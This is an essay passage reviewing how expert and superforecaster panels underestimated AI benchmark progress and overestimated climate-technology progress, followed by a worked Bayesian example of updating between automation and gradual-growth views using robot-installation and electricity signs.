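In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters for forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to the progress that AI actually made on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

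Newer forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best AI would score 33% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. In spring 2026 the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to do software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported 3.1 hours before that survey ended.

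By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had predicted. These two examples are weak evidence, but they fit the view that software improves faster than people expect and heavy equipment more slowly. If so, AGI might arrive sooner than the panel thinks and take longer to change the economy.

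Individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. This is a reason to take 2% growth seriously as a default. But both rules would necessarily miss a break in the trend, so the result helps little in judging whether one will happen. Accuracy on the short-run questions was also not consistently related to beliefs about catastrophes by 2100, so someone with a good record of forecasting AI test results may not be a good judge of growth in 2050.

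### A worked update

Bayes' rule shows how much a sign should change someone's mind. They multiply their starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the sign's probability under one view divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose the choice is between the automation view and the gradual view, and the sign is that firms install at least 2 million industrial robots in 2030. That would take growth of about 24% a year from 542,000 in 2024. The inputs here are illustrative. The sign might have only a 30% chance under the automation view, since Binder says AGI could come as late as 2050, and a 5% chance under the gradual view. It would then be 0.30/0.05 = 6 times as likely under the automation view, so someone who began with odds of 1 to 4 on that view (20%) would move to 6 to 4 (60%) after seeing the sign.

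If the robots don't appear, the ratio is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, and the same person's probability falls only from 20% to 16%. The drop is small because the absence of an event so far is weak evidence against a view that sets no date for it.

| Starting probability of the automation view | If the sign appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.033%, from deBoer's calculation | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 60% | 16% |
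| 30%, from Alexander's | 72% | 24% |

Neither deBoer nor Alexander offered his number as the probability of this view, but the table shows how much the starting point matters. Someone who began at 0.033% would need five independent signs of this strength to think the automation view more likely than not.

Independent signs are hard to find, though. Suppose electricity generation also surged, and someone gave that a ratio of 6 as well. If they started at 20%, the two signs together would raise their probability to 90%. But a country that builds a lot of robot factories needs more power almost regardless of why it builds them, so once the robots have appeared, the extra electricity might warrant a ratio of only 1.5, which would give 69% instead.
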